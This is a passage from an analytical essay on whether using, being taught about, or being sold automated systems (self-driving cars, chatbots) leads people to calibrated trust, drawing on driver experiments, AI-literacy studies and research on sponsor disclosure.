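| Deer runs across the road | No | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Driving at night | Unclear | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |

After the drive, people's trust matched what the cars could do much more closely. Before it, they trusted the cars about 1.0 point more in the two situations every car could handle than in the two that none could. Afterwards the difference was 2.1 points, and two weeks later it was still 2.0. Average trust across all 12 situations fell from about 3.3 to 3.1, so a sponsor looking only at that figure might have called the event a failure.

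Walker and colleagues count all seven changes as improvements. It is doubtful that the one about night driving was an improvement, since they give no evidence that these cars did worse in the dark. The drivers may just have become more cautious about anything they hadn't tried.

It is also unclear what taught them. The event began with a talk on partial automation, and an expert sat beside each driver to explain the car's functions. Most drivers saw the car stray on a tight curve, and their trust fell most there. Walker and colleagues think that driving helped people work out what the car would do in situations they hadn't met, such as encountering a deer, but the expert could have told them. There was no group that heard the talk but stayed out of the cars, so nobody can separate the two explanations.

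This is still the most encouraging of these studies for exposure campaigns. Some of the experts came from car dealers, and the event made drivers trust several functions less. But the ministry paid for the research, and a dealer organising a test drive independently might choose a road with fewer curves.

### Drivers who saw almost nothing go wrong

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what drivers do after a period of nearly perfect automation. The researchers and their 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars. On a test track, a Volvo steered itself behind another car for half an hour, mostly at 70 kilometres an hour. The car in front then swerved to reveal either a dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

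The Volvo braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. The other 76 had to brake or steer, and 21 of them hit the obstacle while looking at it. Seven of the 21 had their hands on the wheel. Sixteen had received half an hour of training, which covered the car's inability to detect objects in the road.

Most drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. They rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. Both groups gave their ratings afterwards, so having to swerve may have lowered the second figure. One driver who crashed explained that the car had felt stable in its lane and had kept a sensible distance throughout, which was true but was no evidence that it could recognise a rubbish bag.

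Even a visible failure didn't always help drivers avoid a later collision. Sixteen of the 76 drivers felt the car drift into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing about it, and five of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later.

All the drivers had the smooth half hour, so the experiment can't show how many would have crashed without it. They also knew they were on a test track, and two of those who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene, so crashes would probably be less common on a real road. But 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, so the task was possible, and the interviews plausibly explain why the rest failed.

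*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Forty-five people drove the same simulated city commute five times over about two weeks. For 22 of them, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. On every drive, the other 23 encountered five situations the automation couldn't handle, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, and an audible warning prompted them to take over.

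Near the end of the last drive, the system failed to respond to a low speed limit and a construction barrier, and gave no warning. Eight people in the group that had seen only flawless automation hit the barrier or came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it, compared with four in the group used to taking over. The group used to taking over also reacted faster, and its average trust over the five drives was lower, at 3.2 out of 5 rather than 3.5.

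The limits may not fully explain why the second group reacted faster. Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies, in spring and autumn, and did not assign people to them at random. The second group trusted the system less even before its first drive. If these people were already more cautious, they might have reacted faster anyway.

Still, the results fit with those from the real cars. Walker's drivers saw the car make a mistake within minutes and became more discriminating. Victor's drivers mostly saw it succeed, and some concluded that it could do things it couldn't. The better a system is, the more often its users will be in the same position as Victor's drivers. A sponsor can address this by including a failure in the demonstration, as Nkusi and colleagues did, although if the car announces its limit, people could also learn to wait for a warning that won't always come.

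### What a ride without a crash can prove

Suppose a system fails at random, on average f times per mile. The chance that it goes n miles without failing is e^(−fn). To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

- e^(−fn) = 0.05
- fn = ln 20, which is about 3
- f = 3/n

By the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n miles without a failure is about 3/n per mile.

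After a failure-free ride of five miles, the bound is 3/5, or 0.6 failures per mile. The ride is therefore good evidence that the car doesn't fail more often than about once every 1.7 miles. It provides almost no evidence about injuries, because human drivers have only a few injury crashes per million miles. A passenger on a five-mile ride couldn't tell a car that injures someone 3 times per million miles from one ten times as dangerous, because the two cars would complete 99.9985% and 99.985% of such rides without an injury.

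A short demonstration ride usually won't reveal that a self-driving system is unsafe. At the rate Liu and colleagues found for Autoware, about one crash every 330 miles, more than 98 in 100 five-mile rides would pass without a crash, and nearly every rider would have seen the system work.

Showing that a car causes fewer than one injury per million miles takes about three million miles of driving without an injury. Someone who rode ten miles every day would need more than 800 years to cover that distance. An injury along the way doesn't prove the car is worse than the target, but it means the test needs more miles.

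Pooling many people's rides helps if someone keeps the records. If SAE's 2,000 rides averaged five miles each, they covered about 10,000 miles. Even with no crashes, that would only have put the crash rate below about one in 3,300 miles, which is still a poor standard for a car. Waymo's published record covers hundreds of millions of miles, enough to provide some evidence about injuries, and people can learn from it without taking a ride.

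The rule also applies only if the test miles resemble the miles people care about. Three million miles in dry weather would reveal little about how often the system fails in snow, and new software could raise or lower the failure rate. When a sponsor picks an easy route, the true failure rate on other roads could be well above the bound.

It can still be reasonable for a passenger to trust a car more after a good ride. Someone who expected a dangerous mistake every mile learns something from five clean miles, because a car that bad would have less than a 1% chance of completing them. A passenger might also notice late braking or a near miss, which happen more often than crashes and could be evidence of crash risk. But a person who already expected the car to manage an ordinary trip has seen only what they expected. If they now think the car is much safer than a human driver, they may be right,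 but the ride doesn't justify that belief.

### Which limits experience reveals

People can learn about frequent, obvious failures from experience. Drivers in Walker's study found out about tight curves this way. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for no visible reason. One learned that this could happen when the car slowed from 80 miles an hour to about 40 on a motorway in perfect weather, and then stopped using the system for about a month. Whether that was the right amount of distrust depends on how often the braking happens, and one driver's experience can't establish that.

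Some people don't learn much even from repeated problems. An LSE article on users of Tesla's Autopilot describes one group who had learned how the system might behave in different situations and prepared for them. Another group had met similar problems but remained much less sure when the next one would come, and they kept using Autopilot with some stress.

Experience with one machine can also raise trust in a different one. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, 24 people tried an automated car and later an automated vehicle for pavements. Thirteen said their trust had carried over from the first to the second. One reasoned that both must work on the same principles because the same people were developing them. That might be a fair guess about two products from one laboratory, but not about taxis from different companies.

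Riding in or using a system is a poor way to learn about rare failures or conditions a person hasn't encountered. People need records of those from far more use than any one person will ever have. The organizers of a demonstration could give passengers figures from such records and tell them which roads and weather the ride left out.

People can also learn nothing from frequent failures if they can't see them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, which is the closest evidence on chatbots, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded people less than half as often if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Each person had just five conversations, so the experiment can't show what months of everyday use would teach them.

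## Does instruction make people better judges of a system?

If people can't discover a system's rare or hidden failures by using it, somebody has to tell them. A good lesson would lead them to rely on the system where it is strong and doubt it where it is weak, rather than only making them more trusting or more suspicious of everything it does.

### One car with two names

Even an accurate lesson can leave people with false beliefs. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., who had never used a system that steers and controls speed at the same time. All of them learned about Cadillac's Super Cruise, with the car's badges covered. Half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and received materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. The other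 half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. In each half, a third read a printed guide, a third watched a video and a third went on a demonstration drive.

Singer and Jenness adapted both versions from Cadillac's guide and brochure. Both included the important safety facts and nothing false, but they presented the information differently. The driver in the AutonoDrive guide smiled with her hands behind her head, while the one in the DriveAssist guide kept her hands in her lap near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the system's limits, which he read quickly in a flat voice.

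Afterwards, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a crash by itself in each of the eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. The car probably wouldn't have avoided a crash in most of them. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving. Only 76% of them knew that the system needed visible lane lines, compared with 96% of the DriveAssist group.

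Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group kept both hands off the wheel 88% of the time and the DriveAssist group 77%. Super Cruise allows this, so it isn't misuse, but it suggests greater confidence. Partway through, the system handed back control with a beep and a flashing red light but no advance notice. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% of drivers took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group.

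The evidence on slow responses is weaker than those percentages suggest. Singer and Jenness had set four seconds as the limit for an appropriate response, and at that limit the difference between the groups could easily have been chance (p = 0.22). The researchers also told slow drivers to take over, and some may have been waiting for that instruction. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which paid for the experiment, reports the five-second result in a fact sheet of the same title but leaves out the four-second one.

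The drive did little to correct false beliefs. Afterwards, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system didn't respond to vehicles beside the car, but only 44% of the AutonoDrive group did. The groups now differed on three of the eight crash situations, down from all eight, but mainly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. The share of that group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. They had few chances on the road to find out that they were wrong.

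People may also forget limits they never encounter. Singer and Jenness describe an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months, using cruise control that adjusts speed to the car in front. The limits they had learned about in training but not experienced tended to disappear from their understanding of the system.

The demonstration drives had mixed results. People who went on one found it more useful than the video for learning how to switch the system on, but they were the least likely to take back control within four seconds. Only 70% of them knew that the car had to be on a motorway-type road before the system would steer, compared with 97% of those who read the guide or watched the video.

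Singer and Jenness had no untrained group, so they can't tell whether the AutonoDrive materials were worse than no training. Many participants seemed to arrive expecting a car that could drive itself, and even the AutonoDrive materials may have corrected that. The name, pictures and tone also varied together, so the study can't show which of them made the AutonoDrive group do worse. The DriveAssist group knew some facts better, but much of the difference was in general confidence. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the car both where that was justified and where it wasn't.

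### Introductions that raise or lower trust

An introduction can also affect what drivers do in an emergency. Singer and Jenness cite a German simulator experiment with a car that could drive itself on a motorway while the driver did something else. Forty people first received an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust. At one point in the drive, they had to take over to avoid a collision. Six people in the trust-promoting group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were the same size, all six collisions would fall in the same group by chance only about 2% of the time.

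The trust-promoting group took control 1.2 seconds later on average than the trust-lowering group, and people who reported more trust spent less time watching the road. So the drivers with lowered trust may have avoided the obstacle because they were more watchful in general, not because they knew better when the car would fail. General caution is worthwhile when a failure could kill someone, but a driver who constantly watches a reliable car gets little benefit from the automation.

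Another German simulator experiment tested the effect of telling people about specific malfunctions in advance. Researchers told about half of 47 participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the car's sensors and make it stop at the roadside. These participants also saw this happen during practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Before the main drive, average trust was 5.2 out of 7 among those told about the specific malfunction and 5.3 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. This offers some reassurance to companies that worry about frightening people by discussing faults.

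The car then malfunctioned for 23 of the participants. Average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the 11 who didn't know the details, and soon recovered. Among the 12 who knew them, it hardly changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. The researchers tested each group's fall separately but didn't test whether the falls differed, and with so few people the difference may be due to chance.

Steady trust isn't necessarily calibrated trust either. If the lesson had improved the drivers' judgement, they should have trusted the car less beside a white lorry and no less on an empty road, but they rated only their trust in the car as a whole.

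### Knowing what a self-driving car is

In JD Power's survey, the share of American vehicle owners who correctly identified full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026. The survey's confidence index, which combines comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying one, was 39 out of 100 in both years.

The trend doesn't prove that knowledge fails to build confidence, though critics of the deficit model might read it that way. Only 15 more people in every 100 gave the right answer. Even if learning it had made each of them 10 points more confident, the index would have risen by only 1.5 points, and news of a crash could have cancelled that out. Nobody controlled who learned what, so the trend can't separate the effect of knowledge from everything else that happened in those two years. It does make a very large effect unlikely, unless something else was pushing confidence down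 at the same time.

The index could also stay flat while people's trust grew more accurate, if some people came to trust Waymo more and a weaker competitor less. On the other hand, people can identify full automation by knowing its definition, without knowing how often any company's cars crash.

Comfort also depends on the stakes. In the same survey, 54% of respondents had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, and 31% had high trust in one to transport children. Even if the vehicle were equally reliable on both trips, it would be sensible to want more evidence before putting a child in it.

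### General lessons about chatbots

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it, so education may make people more cautious. But knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, published by Neuroscience News, describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. Both findings come from comparing people who already differed in many ways. Experiments that give a lesson to some people and not to others are better evidence, especially if the researchers score responses to the system's right and wrong answers separately.

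Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 final-year school students in Estonia. They randomly assigned some to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. The others read only a brief general introduction. The students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four right and four wrong, and chose whether to use each one. The last two rows of the table give sensitivity and bias, calculated from the group averages.

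| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted right answers | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 56% | 49% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The lesson made students more reluctant to accept ChatGPT's answers but, if anything, worse at telling which ones were wrong. They accepted fewer right answers, probably not by chance. They also accepted fewer wrong answers, but that drop was small enough to be chance. Overall, students made the right choice about 57% of the time after the full lesson and about 62% of the time after the brief introduction.

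The experiment was small, and students spent only about four minutes on the full lesson. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people for reading it too fast, which removed careless readers from one group only. They cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. In one of them, participants read a specific warning that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data.

Telling people to be sceptical achieved even less in *Interacting with fallible AI*. The researchers told some of their 131 participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. Those participants accepted wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, and right advice 85% of the time, compared with 86%. Chatbot disclaimers are much like this instruction, but they may work better if they stay on the screen. In another experiment the paper cites, a disclaimer that did so reduced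 reliance on wrong answers.

Extra suspicion can make people's decisions worse when a system is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People overrode it in about 31 of every 100 cases, and the advice was right in about 21 of those 31. A lesson that only led them to override more often would probably have caused more mistakes than it prevented.

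### Practice and disclosure

A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. In the workshop, small groups predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

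Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for the others. They accepted 74% of the good prompts, compared with 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3).

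This looks much more like better judgement than the Estonian result does. Still, pupils' sensitivity to the difference between good and poor prompts was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a gap that could be due to chance. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Clerc and colleagues suspect that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on doubts they would have had anyway. That would be useful too, and a survey wouldn't have detected it, because pupils' answers to questions about AI hardly changed.

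Showing people a system's weaknesses without giving them practice had less effect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave each of 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI system that checks skin images for cancer. One introduction showed that rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of an image could greatly change the system's verdict. Participants then looked at 15 cases and rated how much they trusted each verdict and how accurate they thought it was.

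Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The introduction that revealed the weakness differed clearly from the most basic introduction on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Introductions that gave examples of confident or unconfident verdicts without revealing the weakness had little effect.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But the system performed better on some sets than on others, so this gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating. For the ratings themselves, the figures were about 6% and 5%, which makes the introduction look nearly as important as the cases.

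People's judgement also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since they never learned which verdicts were right.

### Lessons about particular mistakes

General warnings have a built-in weakness, which two measures from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, help to explain. Both apply to a pattern in a model's mistakes, such as "it gets percentages wrong":

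- Coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers
- Error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, including 30 of the 60 that involve percentages. A lesson about percentages has a coverage of 30/100, or 30%, and an error ratio of 30/30, or 1. The warning "AI makes mistakes" has a coverage of 100%, but its error ratio is 100/900, or 0.11, the same as for all the chatbot's answers. People who hear only that warning have no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so all they can do is trust every answer a little less.

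Stringham and colleagues tested specific lessons on 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, for each of 20 questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where the model would fail.

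Participants didn't improve on every subject. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. On the subjects where they got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions those descriptions didn't fit. The study also had no group that saw the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them again.

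Mozannar and colleagues had earlier taught people the same patterns, but the teaching didn't increase the number of questions they answered correctly with the model's help. One likely reason, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, is that people can spot a mistake without knowing the right answer. In the Estonian experiment, students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. A course therefore also has to teach people where else to look for the right answer.

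Seeing the case against an answer may also help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which one-sided explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong. Explanations that gave both sides made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations appeared beside the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a course would have the same effect. But a teacher could easily have students argue against a chatbot's answer before accepting it.

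Specific lessons go out of date when the model changes. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong at least a third of the time, which accounted for 38% of its mistakes. The newer GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11% of its mistakes. Someone who had memorised the older model's five weak spots would have been needlessly suspicious of GPT-4o on at least four of them. Learning GPT-4o's single weak spot would have given no warning about the other 89% of its mistakes.

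## Do audiences allow for the sponsor's interest?

The maker of a chatbot probably knows its weaknesses better than anyone else, but has little reason to build a course around them. One line of economic theory suggests that this needn't matter if people know who paid for a lesson and assume that whatever it leaves out is bad, because the sponsor then gains nothing by leaving it out.

### How silence could give a sponsor away

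*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport it, and his commission grows with how much the buyer purchases. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever he conceals is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

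Suppose companies know the quality of their own systems on a scale from 1 to 5. A company with a 5 will publish its score. Audiences will then assume that a silent company has a score between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so companies with a 4 or a 3 do better by publishing too. That leaves only 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a company with a 2 also publishes. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, and audiences can infer their score from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

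It depends on several assumptions:

- The sponsor can hide facts but can't lie about them. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might ensure this.
- The sponsor has the information, and the audience knows that it does.
- Communicating the information costs nothing.
- The audience can tell when something is missing.
- The audience knows what the sponsor wants it to believe.
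- The audience assumes the worst about anything missing.

Readers who saw only the 92% figure in Cruise's newspaper advertisement could not tell that Cruise also had less impressive figures.

The driverless taxi industry as a whole comes closer to Milgrom's conditions. Every operator knows how far its cars have driven, and anyone can see that Waymo publishes its mileage while some competitors don't. A fully sceptical public would assume those competitors have bad crash rates. That could be unfair, since a company might keep its mileage secret for commercial reasons.

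### A worked example

Suppose half of all AI systems are good and half are poor. Good systems pass a certain test 90% of the time, and poor ones pass it 50% of the time. Each sponsor runs the test once, publishes a pass and hides a failure. Of every 100 systems, 45 good ones and 25 poor ones pass, while 5 good ones and 25 poor ones fail. A careful audience would therefore believe:

- P(good, given a published pass) = 45/70 = 0.64
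- P(good, given silence) = 5/30 = 0.17

The audience's average belief is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.50, which is correct. The sponsor also gains nothing by hiding a failure, because silence lowers the audience's belief just as much as a published failure would.

Now suppose the audience doesn't notice silence. Its belief still rises to 0.64 after a pass but stays at 0.50 when it hears nothing, so its average belief is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.60. Every published result was true and the audience interpreted each one correctly, so its trust is 10 points too high only because it never heard about the failures.

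Even a careful audience can't fully protect itself if a sponsor might have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose only half the sponsors run the test, regardless of how good their systems are. Of every 200 systems, 130 would have no published result, and 55 of those 130 would be good. The audience should now put the probability that an unreported system is good at 55/130, or 0.42, so a sponsor whose system failed does much better by keeping quiet than by publishing. This situation is probably common with chatbots, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run.

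### Do people get suspicious enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess. The sender earned more when the guess was higher.

Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers weren't suspicious enough when a sender reported nothing, so unravelling stopped early. Senders predicted the guessers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions, so withholding a low number was often sensible.

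The guessers already knew what the senders wanted, so they would have learned nothing new from a label disclosing it. They had trouble working out what it meant when a sender withheld a number. The same could easily happen at an OpenAI workshop, where everyone knows who makes ChatGPT but few people would think to ask which of its mistakes the course omits. The game was easier in one respect, because guessers could see that a number was missing, while someone at a workshop has to think of the missing topic first.

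Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when players didn't get repeated feedback. Most people who see a sponsor's material never get feedback, because nobody shows them the failed test afterwards. A column on VoxEU, an economic policy website, discusses the research and recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence".

### When advisers admit their interest

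Disclosing a conflict of interest gives people a reason to discount a sponsor's message, but they also need to know how much to discount it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* using jars of coins. Some participants saw each jar briefly from a distance and estimated its value, with advice from others who had examined it closely.

On average, advisers suggested $16.48 when they earned more for accurate estimates. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested $20.16 if this was kept secret and $24.16 if the estimators knew. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to cancel the extra $4, so disclosure left them worse off.

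Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers might exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel that the warning has given them moral permission. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both mechanisms and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice.

Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure backfires, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may limit the harm. But they think the experiments with encouraging results are often unrealistic, because disclosure works best when participants can plainly see that the adviser is lying on purpose. They argue that in medicine even a disclosed conflict remains dangerous.

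This criticism applies well to sponsored education, where the people teaching a course probably believe most of what they say. The Cruise director who promised that driverless cars would save lives may have been sincere. An audience that looks for signs of lying won't find any in a sincere speaker who has seen more of the evidence for one side.

Competition may restrain advisers more than disclosure does. Deck and Tracy also used jars of coins in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, but their advisers had reputations to protect. The paper suggests that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI companies compete for users, but bad advice damages a company's reputation only if somebody discovers it, and it is much easier to check advice about a jar of coins than a chatbot's answer about a pension.

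None of these experiments tested a company's course about its own product. A company that writes one set of materials for thousands of people has more to lose from exaggeration than a student advising a stranger about coins, but it also has much more money to gain. The experiments are strongest as evidence that people discount advice poorly even when they know about a conflict of interest. They are weaker evidence that a label would make an AI company's teaching more biased.

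When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest in person, some people may also feel more pressure to follow the advice, even though they trust it less, because turning it down could look like an accusation. A friendly workshop leader could have this effect without intending to.

### Sponsors that people don't see

Many people don't allow for a sponsor's interest because they don't notice that a message has a sponsor. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2019), in *Reducing Native Advertising Deception*, showed 738 American adults a news-style article that Bank of America had paid for. A label disclosed this, but only about one in ten participants recognised the article as advertising. Recognition is presumably far higher for a course that carries the company's name, so the finding matters more for sponsored articles and online videos about AI.

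A label can also name an organisation that the audience doesn't recognise. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns from the American midterm elections. Super PACs are political funds that can accept unlimited donations. One of them, Leading the Future, is backed by OpenAI's president and others. It gave $20 million each to Think Big, which targeted Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targeted Republicans.

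Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. Viewers who looked up the payer would have had to trace its funding back another step to find the AI industry's interest. Groups linked to Public First Action, which has received $40 million from Anthropic and wants stricter AI rules, also ran advertisements for candidates of both parties without mentioning AI.

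These advertisements show that a sponsor can comply with disclosure rules and still go almost unnoticed. Company-funded patient groups can hide a drug maker's interest in much the same way. However, the advertisements weren't education, and they contained no information about how well any AI system works.

### When people discount too much

People who do notice the sponsor can also reject good information. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of fictional drugs. They randomly varied how well the trial was designed and whether the summary listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a government research agency) or no funder.

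Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial than when a government agency had, with the odds of greater willingness about half as high. They were much more willing to prescribe after a rigorous trial than after a weak one, but company funding reduced their willingness by a similar amount in both cases.

Some discount is reasonable, because a company might have left other trials unpublished, and readers can't tell that from a summary of one trial. But a rigorous design removes some of the ways a funder can influence a result, so it should usually reduce the discount. Since the drugs didn't exist, nobody can say how large the right discount was.

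Adding partners may not solve this problem. In *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships*, Besley and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge research projects involving different combinations of a university, a government agency, a non-profit group and a food company. People thought worse of projects that included the company, even when it had other partners. A coalition such as PAVE could therefore be less credible than its non-profit members are on their own.

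In the worked example, excessive discounting makes people too distrustful. Suppose they treat every published pass as worthless because the sponsor paid for the test, but still treat silence as a failure. Their belief stays at 0.50 after a pass and falls to 0.17 after silence, so it averages 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.40. This is 10 points too low, an error as large as that of the people who ignored silence.

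### The poll on AI campaign money

In October 2026 the advocacy group Guardrails Action published a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres.

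The group behind the poll has an interest too. Guardrails Action belongs to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that month that the alliance would spend $1.2 million against candidates backed by the AI industry. A poll showing that AI money repels voters could discourage candidates from taking it, and the alliance would have had little reason to publicise a poll showing that voters didn't care. Readers should therefore consider that unfavourable results may have gone unpublished here as well, though that is no reason to dismiss this one.

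The poll also measured what people say they would do if they learned about a donation, but many would never learn of one because few of the advertisements reveal the connection. A voter can also refuse to support a candidate because of the industry's influence and still believe what the candidate says about AI. So the poll is good evidence that the industry's money is unpopular, but only indirect evidence that people would reject accurate information from an AI company.

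Evidence from the election campaign is mixed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the funders had realised how unpopular AI had become. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that challenging the industry wasn't doing candidates serious political harm. Yet in Utah, Representative Blake Moore, who hadn't opposed a large data centre, won his primary against an opponent who had attacked his position on it. His voters evidently cared about other things or agreed with him.

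### What a useful label includes

A label that gives only the sponsor's name corrects people's beliefs if they didn't already know who was paying and can judge how much that matters. It fails if they overlook it, don't recognise the name, or already know the sponsor and still don't ask what the material leaves out. It overcorrects if the name leads them to ignore the evidence. This is probably most likely when people already distrust the sponsor, as many Nevadans did when the nuclear industry campaigned for a waste site there.

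People can discount a sponsor's evidence more accurately if they also know how the sponsor chose it. Suppose a company runs the test from the worked example three times, with independent results, and always publishes only its best result. Someone who sees a pass and thinks the company ran the test once will put the probability that the system is good at 0.64. But 99.9% of good systems and 87.5% of poor ones would pass at least once in three attempts, so the probability is only 0.53.

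The complete results would be even more informative. The chance that the system is good is 0.07 if it passed one of three tests and 0.85 if it passed all three. A label giving only the company's name would be the same in both cases, but people could use a label with the number of tests passed and run to decide which way to adjust their trust. To make such labels credible, companies could register each test with an outside body before running it, so that a missing result would be easy to spot.

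## What drug-company education did to beliefs about medicines

Drug companies have to register most trials of their medicines in a public American database, and regulators examine the results before a medicine goes on sale. Researchers can therefore compare what people believe about a drug with how often it helps and harms, a direct check that few uses of a chatbot allow. If patients think a pill prevents a heart attack in 20 people out of 100, and the figure in trials is 2, their overtrust is 18 percentage points.

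The comparison with AI is weak in some ways. A pill contains the same chemical every year, while a chatbot may change within months. Patients usually need a doctor's agreement to get a prescription drug, so a company has to persuade both of them. Because opioids can make people dependent, false beliefs about them have unusually lasting consequences. Belief can also change how well a drug works, whereas trusting a chatbot more doesn't make its answers more accurate. In *What Are the Public Health Effects of Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising?*, a debate between Almasi, Stafford and colleagues (2006), two of the contributors suggest that advertising to patients might strengthen a drug's placebo effect.

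### What Purdue taught about opioids

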